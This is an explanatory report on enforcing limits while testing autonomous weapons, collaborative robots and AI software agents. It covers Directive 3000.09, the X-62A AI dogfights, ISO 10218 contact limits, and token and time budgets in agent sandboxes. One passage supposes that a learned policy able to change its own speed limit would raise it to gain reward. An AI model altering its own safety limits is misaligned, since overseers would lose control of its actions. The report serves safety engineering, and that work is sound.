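Metal stops on a gun mount can limit the area at risk by preventing the barrel from turning too far. Halving the firing arc halves that area, although the shells still travel just as far. Time limits have to suit the rate of fire. A gun that fires 1,100 rounds a minute can fire about 180 in ten seconds, so even a one-minute limit may be of little use without a limit on ammunition.

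### What US policy requires

The main US policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention.

The directive requires weapons to be designed so that, in use, they complete engagements within a period and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or obtain more input from the operator. This is less strict than a hard cap because the operator can let the engagement continue. The directive gives no figures for time or area and does not require separate hardware to enforce the limits. It also sets no limit on rounds or the number of engagements, though its reference to "other relevant environmental and operational constraints"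 could cover both.

The directive's rules for testing require realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures, along with analysis of unexpected behaviour. After initial operational testing, developers must check that any further changes have not weakened critical safety features. The tests must also establish whether the weapon keeps to its limits of time and area, but the rules do not limit how many rounds a tester may load or how large the test area may be. The test plan and the range's own safety rules determine both. For major programmes, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the plans for operational and live-fire tests.

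Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The directive defines fielding as operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments", and in major programmes formal development begins only at a set milestone, so an early prototype could apparently fire live rounds in a test before either review. Some weapons are exempt from both reviews, such as supervised systems that defend a crewed ship against incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews when military need is urgent, but the waiver provision does not cover the directive's testing rules.

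Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for requiring "appropriate levels" of human judgment without making clear what is appropriate or who decides. The limits on time and area have a similar weakness because they depend on what the commander intends. If a commander intends a weapon to search a whole province for a week, a limit of that size is consistent with the directive but offers civilians little protection.

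The directive may also have changed recently. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) gave January 2023 as the date of the latest update. On June 5 a presidential memorandum ordered a new update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defence secretary in a letter what would offset the risks if the revision sped up fielding or compressed testing. Gallego (2026) described the existing procedures as ensuring, among other things, that weapons "are geographically delimited in use". The 90 days ended on September 3, so the 2023 wording is worth checking against any newer version.

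### The UN talks

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. In 2023 the convention's group of government experts agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a system can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. Later drafts, known as the rolling text, kept such limits. The International Committee of the Red Cross had proposed a similar list in 2021, partly so that people using a weapon could still judge each specific attack.

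These limits are meant for use in war, so a state could comply with all of them and still test a weapon with too much ammunition too close to a town. "Scale" could mean rounds, engagements or the number of weapons in an operation, and the difference matters when one program controls a swarm.

The proposals still cannot be enforced as treaty law. The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what should follow the experts' work. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to opposition from Russia and the United States. Because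 the new work requires consensus, either country can continue to block a binding limit.

The same convention's 1996 rules already set a binding time limit on anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of these mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. To meet the stricter figure, each mine needs a backup that makes it inoperable, for example when its battery runs down. An agreement on autonomous weapons could likewise require a mechanism that ends the weapon's operation and a physical limit in case that mechanism fails.

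### The X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified so that its flight computers can imitate other aircraft. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it with the Air Force to test whether AI could fly a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft. The programme increased the danger in stages:

1. In August 2020, AI programs from eight teams fought one another in simulation. The winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, partly through head-on gun attacks that Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision.
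2. In December 2022, AI flew the real X-62A against simulated opponents. A mistake could endanger the aircraft and its crew, but there was no second aircraft to hit.
3. Over 21 flights up to September 2023, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.
4. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. It began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose passes.

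Safety pilots were on board throughout the flights and could switch the AI off. The aircraft's control system could also disengage the AI and return control to the pilots if the aircraft exceeded set flight limits. The AI had to follow the safety rules that human pilots follow in training, such as keeping a minimum distance from the other aircraft. According to DARPA, the safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights.

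Several of the limits were physical. The dogfights used simulated weapons, so a bad decision to fire could not hurt anyone, and the AI faced one known opponent in military airspace. The main remaining danger was collision. DARPA said the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined closing speed, they could have collided in about 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot would have had very little time to notice and correct a mistake, so at that point the crew depended mostly on the planned separation and the evidence from earlier flights.

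### Three accidents

On October 12, 2007, a 35 mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and wounded others at the South African army's Lohatlha training area. The accident happened in a live-fire exercise, not a test. Early press reports blamed the gun's computer and described hundreds of rounds fired in all directions. A military inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. Later accounts describe a burst of 15 to 20 rounds as the gun swung towards neighbouring guns. At about 1,100 rounds a minute, that burst would have lasted around a second.

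If the later accounts are right, a modest ammunition cap would not have helped, because only a load of fewer than 15 rounds would have shortened the burst, and nobody could have reached a stop button in time. The gun either had no metal stops to limit its arc of fire or had stops that failed. Stops strong enough to keep the barrels pointing away from the other guns would probably have saved the soldiers.

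The second accident involved the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships against missiles and does select its own targets. On June 4, 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft had left the area in which the gun could engage it.

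The exercise therefore had an area limit, but that limit depended on one person's timing. A lock on the firing circuit that released only when tracking showed the aircraft outside the danger area would have been more reliable. An ammunition cap would have done little, because the Phalanx fires at least 50 rounds a second and needs only a short burst to destroy an aircraft.

More recent accidents in US Navy trials of autonomous boats did not involve gunfire. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support vessel, throwing its captain into the water. In a later trial off California, one autonomous boat stalled and another hit it and ran over its deck. Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error.

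The useful limit for the boat under tow would have been on engine power. If the crew had closed a fuel valve by hand before attaching the line, the software could not have kept the engine running. Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not have required this precaution for an unarmed boat.

### How much a limited test shows about combat

The military objection to tight limits is that they remove the conditions in which a weapon is most likely to fail. A test with one known target, no jamming and no civilians nearby shows little about how the weapon would perform on a crowded battlefield where the enemy uses decoys. Testing without ammunition is very safe, but testers learn little about what happens when the weapon fires. Directive 3000.09 partly supports this objection by requiring realistic tests. It also states that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

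Small tests also provide weak statistical evidence. Suppose a weapon completes 21 identical trials without attacking a wrong target. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)²¹. This falls to 5% when p is about 13%, so the testers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 13%. To show a rate below 1%, they would need about 300 trials without a failure, and the result would still apply only to the conditions tested.

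The usual reply is that testers can lift the limits in stages. They can begin with simulated weapons on a real aircraft, then fire live rounds at unmanned targets on an empty range, and later add jamming and decoys. Each stage gives them evidence about the next while an error can still do only limited damage. In the X-62A programme, the team flew the AI against simulated opponents for ten months and repeatedly changed the software before it faced a human pilot.

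This is a good answer for many mechanical and software faults, but it has two weaknesses. A software change can make results from earlier stages less relevant, and 100,000 changed lines can contain many new faults. Removing two limits together may also expose a problem that did not appear when either was removed alone. For example, a weapon might recognise decoys and cope with jamming in separate tests but fail when it faces both. Repeating earlier tests and trying limits in combination reduces these risks but requires more time, aircraft and ammunition.

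Commanders can also keep some of the test limits when a weapon is in use. If it has passed its tests only over open sea and for no more than two hours at a time, they can restrict it to those conditions until there is evidence for wider use. The test results then apply more closely to actual missions, although an enemy may still try something the testers did not think of.

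## Force and speed limits on robots under test

A robot built to work beside people eventually has to be tested near them, so its limits must make a collision survivable. Engineers limit its force, torque (the turning effect of a joint's motor), speed and workspace (the region it can reach).

No single limit on force, torque, speed or workspace is enough alone. A steady push of 30 N, about the weight of a 3 kg bag, accelerates a 10 kg arm from rest to 1.7 m/s over half a metre. The arm then has 15 joules of kinetic energy, so it can hit hard even though the push was gentle. A torque limit of 50 N·m allows a force of 50 N at one metre from the joint but 250 N at 20 cm. A speed limit reduces the energy of an impact, but a slow arm can still crush a hand against a table. A workspace limit can keep the arm away from the table, but it can't stop a person from walking within the arm's reach.

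### The 2025 edition of ISO 10218

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) covers the robot itself, including mechanical stops, software limits on its movement, and limits on its stopping time and distance. Part 2 covers the complete installation. The EU recognised both parts on September 7, 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. Manufacturers who follow them can therefore presume they meet the EU safety requirements the standards cover.

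People often have to stand near a robot while they program or test it. In manual mode they hold down an enabling switch, and the robot stops if they release it. The standard caps the reduced speed for this work at 250 mm/s. If a person takes half a second to react, a robot at that speed moves 12.5 cm in the meantime, plus the distance it needs to stop.

Part 1 also creates a class of weak robots, Class I, whose safety controls can meet a lower standard of reliability. Taczała, a product manager at Mitsubishi Electric, gives its thresholds as a mass of 10 kg, a force of 50 N and a speed of 250 mm/s. Most industrial robots exceed at least one of these and belong to Class II.

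### From pain to speed

For robots that may touch people in normal work, the standard uses contact limits that first appeared in 2016 in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the standard's 2025 edition adopted these limits unchanged. The limits are in an informative annex, so they are guidance rather than binding requirements.

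The limits are meant to keep contact near the onset of pain, well below the level that causes injury. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a small probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults to find the pressure at which pain began. Many of the force limits are based on weaker evidence. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from the German accident insurers' association DGUV, describes searches of earlier literature for injury data. For brief impacts, the specification allows twice the limits for slow, sustained contact, except on the skull, forehead and face.

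To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers model the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents the tissue, and its stiffness is k. Zanella and colleagues set out the derivation:

1. A robot with effective mass m_robot moves at speed v towards a stationary body part with effective mass m_human.
2. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that speed is m_robot × v / (m_robot + m_human).
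3. By then the pair has lost kinetic energy of ½μv², where μ = 1/(1/m_human + 1/m_robot). The spring now holds that energy.
4. A spring under force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest safe speed:

v_max = F / √(μk)

The force peaks at the point of greatest compression, so what happens afterwards doesn't matter. The speed is the robot's speed relative to the person, so the robot is allowed less speed of its own when the person is moving towards it.

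*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for the chest: a force limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. For a brief impact, the force limit doubles to 280 N. The specification estimates the robot's effective mass as half its moving mass plus its payload, so an arm with 18 kg of moving parts and a 1 kg payload counts as 10 kg. The reduced mass μ is then 8 kg, and the highest speed is 280 / √(8 × 25,000), or 0.63 m/s. At that speed, the chest absorbs about 1.6 joules.

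Experiments on volunteers support the stiffness used in this calculation but not the force limit. *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* (Behrens and Zimmermann, 2021) used data from over 100 people struck with a pendulum or pressed with a probe. It reports a stiffness of 25.6 N/mm at the breastbone, almost the same as the specification's figure, but a force limit of only 110 N. With those values, the highest speed falls to 0.24 m/s.

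| Body region | Impact limit in the specification | Limit from volunteer tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chest (breastbone) | 280 N | 110 N |
| Abdomen | 220 N | 80 N |
| Forearm (muscle) | 320 N | 170 N |
| Thigh (muscle) | 440 N | 220 N |
| Palm | 280 N | 360 N |

Even the lower limits permit some pain. Behrens and Zimmermann set them at the 75th percentile of the forces measured, so about three-quarters of people would feel slight pain before the force reached the limit. A robot that complies with the specification could therefore hurt most people it hits in the chest, though pain starts at forces well below those that cause injury.

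### Trapped hands and other errors in the model

The formula gives a much lower speed if the body part cannot move away. For a hand, the specification limits force to 140 N, or 280 N for an impact, and uses a stiffness of 75 N/mm and an effective mass of 0.6 kg. The same 10 kg robot can hit a free hand at up to 1.36 m/s. If the hand is flat against a table, its effective mass is treated as infinite, so μ equals the robot's full 10 kg. The 140 N limit then applies instead of the doubled one, and the highest speed is 0.16 m/s.

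Zanella and colleagues criticise the specification for lowering the force in such cases without changing the mass. This would allow a speed of 0.68 m/s against the trapped hand, at which the model predicts a peak force of 588 N, more than four times the limit. Even the 250 mm/s cap for manual work would produce 217 N, so the cap gives people time to react but doesn't guarantee a painless collision.

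The formula can also be too strict. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports that, in collision tests, a robot with a touch-sensitive soft cover could safely move at 0.45 m/s when the cover triggered an emergency stop, while the formula allowed only 0.13 m/s. For heavy robots, the formula can be too lenient. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that the simple estimate of robot mass leads to excessive forces with such robots. Engineers should therefore use the formula only as a starting point and measure the forces on the finished installation.

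Cautious assumptions slow a robot down, however. Zanella and colleagues calculate that one widely used research robot arm can move at only about 0.10 m/s if it must always assume it could trap someone's face. It could move more than ten times as fast if it could tell that it would hit only a person's arm or torso and that the person would have room to recoil.

### Keeping the limit out of the policy's control

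A learned policy is a program, trained rather than written by hand, that chooses the robot's movements. In reinforcement learning it improves by trial and error, so some of its early movements will be bad. If the policy could change its own speed limit, training that rewarded faster work would tend to raise the limit. A good enough result can outweigh a penalty for high force, just as it can outweigh an impact penalty.

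Engineers put the limit in a separate controller between the policy and the motors. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey, describes this arrangement, in which the policy plans the task and a downstream controller enforces safe motion. The policy can request any speed, but the controller passes on only what the limit allows.

A safety-rated controller must also meet a reliability target. IBF Solutions gives the default for the reduced-speed function as performance level d, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence by running the robot would take about three million hours, or some 340 years, without a failure. Further training could change the robot's policy and make the earlier hours irrelevant. A small fixed program on duplicated hardware is much easier to analyse.

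The EU's new Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour, according to a European Parliament summary. When a learned policy controls the robot, a conventional limiter beneath it keeps the safety function out of that category.

The controller also needs trustworthy inputs, because a wrong number from the policy can weaken the limit without changing it. Suppose the robot in the chest example picks up a 5 kg part, but the policy reports a 1 kg payload. At the permitted 0.63 m/s, the peak force rises from 280 N to 319 N.

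Some research controllers enforce an energy budget. Zanella and colleagues describe virtual energy tanks, in which software starts with a fixed number of joules and subtracts the energy that the controller sends to the robot. If the tank is too small, the robot may stop before finishing its task. If it is too large, the limit never takes effect, and the robot can release a dangerous amount of energy at once. Some designs therefore also limit power, the rate of energy use. Others count energy that comes from outside, such as from a person pushing the arm.

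### A robot that learned under a force limit

In *SHaRe-RL*, Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) trained a small industrial arm, the UR3e, to plug in electrical connectors with a clearance of 0.2 to 0.4 mm. The policy chose movements ten times a second from camera images and measurements of force and position. A lower control layer, running 500 times a second, limited the force the policy could command.

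The limit was 30 N and 10 N·m while the arm moved freely, but it tightened on contact:

F_limit = 30 N × α

The factor α is 1 when the arm touches nothing and shrinks as the measured force rises. Under steady contact it settled at one-sixth, which lowered the force limit to 5 N. The torque limit fell in the same way to 0.5 N·m.

The team gave the policy 20 demonstrations and three hours of training, during which a person could take over at any time. The policy then inserted the connector in all 20 test attempts, averaging 3.5 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for a human expert operating the arm. A method without the built-in sequence of steps succeeded in 65% of attempts. In a separate collision test, the team commanded 20 N against a rigid stop. Over 20 trials, the force settled to within 1 N of the 5 N target in an average of 0.3 seconds.

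The tight limit evidently left enough force for the job. When people guided the arm to record demonstrations, they succeeded every time with the changing limit and 90% of the time with a more conventional fixed one. The safety evidence is weaker, because twenty successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, and human corrections kept the policy away from some bad movements during training. The 5 N limit protects the connector and gripper well, but the force takes time to settle and the initial impact depends on the arm's speed, so a person near the arm would still need a safety-rated speed limit.

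### Self-driving vehicles

Regulators also limit how fast and where companies can test vehicles on public roads. In April 2020, California allowed the company Nuro to test two driverless delivery vehicles in parts of two counties near San Francisco. The vehicles could travel only in fair weather, at no more than 25 mph, on streets with a speed limit of 35 mph or less.

At any useful speed, a vehicle exceeds the contact limits for robots. A 1,500 kg car at 25 mph has about 94,000 joules of kinetic energy, some 60,000 times what the chest absorbed in the worked example. The speed cap instead makes deaths less likely and gives the vehicle more chance to stop. Driving at 25 mph rather than 35 mph roughly halves both the energy and the braking distance.

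A low speed limit does not always prevent injury. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at roughly 7 mph. No practical speed cap would have prevented that second movement. The car needed to detect that someone was underneath it and stay still.

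### Gentle robots with dangerous tools

A limit on contact energy is based on the assumption that the robot's own motion causes the harm, but a knife can injure someone even at low force. Suppose a robot presses with 5 N on a blade, and the blade touches skin along 10 mm of an edge 0.01 mm wide. The pressure is 5,000 N/cm², far above the 1,000 N/cm² that Zanella and colleagues associate with the sharp pain of a needle. This contact would exceed a pressure limit while staying within force and speed limits.

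Even a pressure limit is useless when a robot can operate a valve or a switch. Turning a valve a quarter-turn against 5 N·m takes about 8 joules. If the valve releases a cubic metre of natural gas, burning that gas yields roughly 38 million joules. Pressing a button with 5 N over 4 mm takes 0.02 joules and can start a 5 kW saw, which draws 5,000 joules every second. In both cases the robot stays within its own energy limit, but that limit doesn't bound the harm because most of the energy comes from the gas or the saw's power supply.

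A lower force limit would help only if it left the robot too weak to operate the valve or button. A workspace limit is more useful. If mechanical stops keep the arm a metre away from the button, the robot cannot press it, whatever commands the policy outputs.

### Assessing the whole task

Robot-safety engineers usually reply that nobody should judge a robot by its force and speed alone. In Part 2 of the standard, ISO (2025) defines the robot application to include the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery. ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" there, and states that only an application can be validated as collaborative. In the introduction, it gives the example of a small hot metal bolt, which is a harmful payload, unlike a large box of paper tissues.

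Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots applied the same reasoning to a force-limited robot handling a knife. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016), she said such an application is not acceptable as collaborative and "should be properly guarded". She also pointed to a published method for task-based risk assessment. An assessment of this kind goes roughly as follows:

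1. List every task, including setting up, cleaning and clearing jams.
2. For each task, identify what could hurt someone, including tools, materials and connected machines.
3. Judge how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid it.
4. Remove or reduce the hazard, then assess what remains.

For the knife, testers could begin with a blunt dummy blade and later put the robot behind a fence. For the valve, they could lock the gas supply closed upstream and test with low-pressure compressed air. For the saw, they could disconnect the power or fit an interlock that prevents it from starting while anyone is near. These measures limit the outside energy directly, so they work even if the policy makes a mistake.

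This answers the objection well when a robot repeats a known task. It is less convincing for a robot that receives open-ended instructions, such as "tidy the workshop", and chooses its own tools. The assessor, like a tester who weights actions by their possible harm, may fail to foresee a dangerous action, such as the robot pushing a screwdriver into an electrical socket. The standard also assumes an industrial workplace with adult workers and little or no public access, so its measures may not suit a home.

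Testers can reduce the problem by assessing everything within the robot's reach instead of trying to predict what it will do. They might clear the room of sharp tools, lock the valves and allow only a short list of objects. If the robot has a network connection, they also have to check which machines it can switch on remotely, because a workspace limit does not restrict those commands.

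## Limits on tokens, time and computing in agent sandboxes

A software agent works through computers, so testers limit its computing rather than its force or speed. They can cap its programs' use of processor and memory, the time it has, the number of steps it takes, and the tokens its model reads and writes. These limits apply at different points in a run, and some take effect only after the agent has exceeded them.

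Inspect, the testing software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has limits on tokens, time and computing. Suppose a tester uses it to have an agent find a fault in a small program. The agent's commands run in a container, a kind of sandbox in which programs share the host computer's operating system but normally see only their own files. The model reads the conversation so far and writes a reply, which may request commands. Inspect runs them in the container and adds the output to the conversation, which the model then reads again in full.

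The table shows where each limit acts in that run. Its values come from separate examples in the institute's guide to limits and in *Sandboxing*, UK AISI's manual page on containers, so a tester would not normally use them all together.

| Limit | Example | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | 1 processor | Continuously, by slowing programs down |
| Memory | 0.5 GB | When programs need more |
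| One command | 3 minutes | While the command is running |
| Output of one command | 10 MB | When the output returns to Inspect |
| Messages | 30 | Before each model call and as new messages arrive |
| Turns | 300 | After each reply from the model |
| Tokens | 512,000 | At each model call |
| Cost | $2 | At each model call |
| Whole run | 15 minutes | At almost any moment, even partway through a step |

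The operating system enforces the processor and memory limits. A program that reaches its processor limit runs more slowly, while Linux will usually kill one that exceeds its container's memory limit. Docker, the software that runs these containers, can also cap the number of processes, which stops a faulty program from filling the machine with copies of itself. The manual's example leaves this cap unset.

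These limits apply to each container separately. By default, Inspect runs up to twice as many Docker sandboxes as the machine has processors. On a machine with 16 processors, 32 agents could together use 16 GB of memory and request 32 processors' worth of work. Each would then get about half the processor time its cap permits, and some might reach the 15-minute limit only because they were sharing processors.

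A command that hangs uses three of the agent's 15 minutes, so five such commands use up the run. If a command produces more than 10 MB of output, Inspect keeps only the end and still reports success, so the agent may not learn that the beginning is missing. According to UK AISI's *Agent Bridge*, Inspect also cuts most tool results to 16 KB by default before the model reads them. That is perhaps 4,000 tokens of English text, so this limit also protects the token budget.

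A turn is one reply from the model, which can request several commands, so a limit of 300 turns doesn't determine how many commands the agent may run. The guide lists no separate limit on tool calls, though testers can write their own. The message limit restricts commands more directly, because the output of each command counts as a message. If the conversation starts with two messages, an agent that runs one command per turn adds two messages per turn and reaches the limit of 30 after 14 turns. An agent that runs four commands per turn adds five messages per turn and reaches the limit during its sixth turn, after requesting 24 commands.

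In Inspect, only the time limits interrupt work in progress. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.util*, a reference page for programmers, describes the checks on messages, turns, tokens and cost as "cooperative", because the code that uses the resource has to report its use and check whether it can continue. Time limits don't depend on such reports. Docker's tool for running agents checks even its time limit only between steps. Inspect doesn't treat reaching a limit as an error, and it scores whatever the agent has produced so far, nearly always as a failure.

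### Steps and tokens

Token use grows faster than the number of turns because the model rereads the conversation each time. If the conversation starts at s tokens and each turn adds a more, then after n turns the model has read a total of

ns + a × n(n − 1)/2

With s and a both at 2,000, the total is 420,000 tokens after 20 turns and 1.64 million after 40. The agent would pass the 512,000 limit on turn 23, which alone requires it to read 46,000 tokens. A single call can therefore overshoot the limit by a large amount, since the last call usually comes when the conversation is longest. Testers who don't want long conversations to use up the budget can have Inspect count only the tokens the model writes.

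A step limit is a poor substitute for a limit on tokens or cost. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) ran a task that tends to loop in three popular agent frameworks, with limits of 20, 5 and 4 steps. In each framework, all 30 runs spent more than the target of $0.02. In a similar test on other models, spending under a step limit reached almost 14 times the target. Khan found operators relying on step limits to control spending, although the limits were not designed for that.

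### Reserving tokens before a call

A cap can be enforced exactly if the system can calculate how much each step will use before running it. In the 1990s, General Magic developed Telescript, a language for programs that travelled between computers. Each program carried a permit that could limit its lifetime, size and use of resources. The cryptocurrency network Ethereum charges "gas" for every instruction a program runs. The user sets a gas limit, pays for it up front and gets a refund for any gas left over. The network calculates how much gas each instruction needs before running it, and stops the program if there isn't enough left.

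Software can measure a prompt before sending it to a language model, but nobody knows how long the reply will be until the model has written it. Ye and Tan conclude that a meter outside the model cannot stop a single very long call and can only block the calls after it.

Suppose an agent has a budget of 10,000 tokens and has used 8,500. Its next call will read 800 tokens and may write up to 1,200, so it could use 2,000. A meter that counts only past use shows 1,500 tokens left and allows the call. If the reply uses all 1,200 tokens, the total reaches 10,500.

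To prevent this, the meter has to reserve the most tokens the call could use before the call starts. Since 8,500 + 2,000 is more than 10,000, it blocks the call, and 1,500 tokens go unused. It could instead lower the maximum reply to 700 tokens so that the call fits exactly, but the answer might be cut off. TokenOps, a cost-control system from Microsoft, can do either.

In general, the meter allows a call only if

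u + q + r ≤ B

Here B is the budget, u the amount used so far, q the amount reserved for calls still in progress, and r the most the next call could use. When the call ends, the meter releases r and adds the amount actually used to u. As long as no call uses more than its reservation, u cannot exceed B.

Khan's $0.02 test also included two tools that counted dollars but checked the total only after each call. Both overspent in all 30 runs, while a meter that reserved funds in advance never did. These runs used a setting that removes most of the model's randomness, so 30 runs are not much stronger evidence than one. But the reserving meter also stayed within its cap in 160 more runs at several levels of randomness.

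Some cloud services reserve tokens in the same way to enforce their rate limits. According to AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*, the service deducts the prompt plus the maximum reply from a customer's quota when a request starts, then returns any unused tokens. Microsoft documents a similar rule for the data platform Databricks, which immediately refuses a request whose maximum reply would exceed the limit.

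A provider can also enforce a limit during a call. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint* describes a per-minute quota on output tokens that stops the model partway through a reply. The provider can count tokens as the model writes them, so the restriction that Ye and Tan describe applies only to meters outside the provider's systems.

### When the estimate is wrong

A safe reservation is usually much larger than the call needs. In an extreme example from AWS re:Post's *TPM RPM quota monitoring dashboard for Amazon Bedrock*, a customer sends a 1,000-token prompt without setting a maximum reply length. The service assumes the reply could reach the model's limit of 64,000 tokens, so it reserves 65,000 in total, but the reply is only 100 tokens long.

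Khan's default estimator reserves tokens for each call based on the length of the request in bytes. Over 5,190 calls, it reserved an average of 6.2 times the tokens actually used, with a median of 2.5 times. Unused tokens return to the budget after each call, so over-reservation matters mostly when the budget is nearly empty or many calls run at once.

In a trial with a $0.05 cap, Khan's meter let an agent finish 22 of 40 tasks, then blocked the rest after the agent had spent $0.0404. The average task cost about $0.0018, but the meter reserved an estimated cost of about $0.0104 for it. The remaining $0.0096 was therefore too little to start another task, although it would probably have paid for five more. Counting the request's tokens exactly before each call brings the estimate close to the actual cost but adds roughly one to two seconds per call.

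Estimates that are too low are worse because they let usage exceed the cap. For some requests with complicated tool descriptions, Khan's byte count came to only about half the tokens the provider billed, so the estimator doubles its result.

Hidden reasoning is harder to budget for. Many models generate intermediate reasoning before the visible reply, and providers bill for those tokens even when customers cannot read them. Inspect counts them as output tokens, but the number is available only after the call. Khan reports that the maximum reply length does not limit these tokens on reasoning models, which leaves the meter with no upper bound to reserve. In the 10,000-token example, a full-length reply with 8,000 tokens of reasoning would bring the total to 18,500.

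Past calls are also a poor guide to how many tokens the next one will use. Microsoft cites research in which reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as a plain model on a trivial question. Reservation still works if the provider's maximum covers both reasoning and the reply. If it doesn't, Khan recommends using the provider's controls on reasoning as the main limit and reservation as a backup.

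A time limit can also interfere with token counting. If it cancels a call while the model is still writing, the provider may never send the final count. Khan's software takes the cautious approach and counts the whole reservation as used when a call fails.

### A catalogue of 63 overruns

Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026, across 21 agent frameworks on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which agents used more resources than their operators intended. Khan started with projects that at least 1,000 users had starred, then kept those that offered a budget setting or had a report about runaway spending. Khan searched their bug reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", found 167 candidates and kept 110, including the 63 confirmed cases. Most of the other 47 were requests for a budget feature or admissions by developers that one was missing.

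The catalogue shows that overruns recur in software from many independent teams, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are, because Khan chose projects partly for having the problem and had no count of the runs that stayed within budget. The 63 overruns would be 0.006% of the total if the 21 frameworks had run a million tasks altogether, and 0.6% if they had run 10,000. The true number of overruns is probably higher than 63, since many users never file a public report and the catalogue leaves out closed commercial products.

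Khan tested whether the search terms had created the pattern by looking at 20 popular projects chosen without them, and found relevant reports in 12. This makes it less likely that the problem is limited to the original sample. But the result doesn't show what share of runs had the problem, and only one person classified those reports.

A second person classified the entries in the main catalogue without seeing the first set of labels. The two agreed on 89% of entries when sorting bugs from feature requests and developers' admissions. They agreed much less about causes, so Khan's breakdown of them is only a rough guide. The largest group, 27 of the 110 entries, involves agents that keep retrying after a failure. Another 22 involve software that did not show costs properly, and 11 involve delegation.

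Individual cases of excessive use are informative even without data on how common they are. One Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because of a loop in the feature that shortens long conversations. In another case, a component that observed an agent's work used up to 2 million tokens in a single call. A step limit would have counted that call as one step, and a token meter that checked usage only after the call would have been too late to stop it.

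Khan found no case in which someone prevented an overrun before a user paid for it. This is to be expected in a catalogue of overruns, because a limit that works rarely leads to a bug report.

### Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan propose putting all of an agent's limits into one formal specification, which they call an Agent Contract:

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

I is the input the agent receives, O the output it must deliver, and S the tools and skills it may use. R contains the resource budgets and T the time limits. Φ defines success, and Ψ lists the conditions that end the run whether or not the agent has succeeded. A contract for a code-review agent might provide one proposed change, require a list of faults, permit only a test program, and allow 50,000 tokens and ten minutes.

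Every run under a contract ends in one of four states: fulfilled if the agent succeeds within its limits, violated if a resource runs out, expired if time runs out, or terminated if someone cancels it. Recording these states separately helps a tester tell whether a failed agent needed more tokens or more time.

In the main experiment, one agent wrote solutions to 70 programming problems while another tested them and asked for changes. With a contract, the pair had 50,000 tokens and up to three rounds, and the software showed them how much remained. Without one, they had up to six rounds and no token limit. The contract cut average use by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461.

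The token cap cannot have caused that saving, because no run reached 50,000 tokens. A single run that did would have raised the variance for runs under contract to about three times the 10.1 million that Ye and Tan report. The saving must have come from the limit on rounds and the messages about the budget. The number of solved problems also fell, from 42 to 37. Ye and Tan note that this difference is not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

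A second experiment gave three agents a shared budget of 100,000 tokens for each of 50 research topics. The software never allotted more than the total, but one agent with an allotment of 40,000 used 56,000 before the software halted it, because the meter checked token use only between actions.

The other two experiments were smaller. On 50 logic puzzles, a model solved 70% with no extended reasoning and 30 seconds per puzzle, and 86% with moderate reasoning and 90 seconds. About a quarter of the runs under the tighter limits timed out. On 24 crisis-communication tasks, contracts cut token use by 23% without a significant change in quality.

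### Dividing a budget among agents

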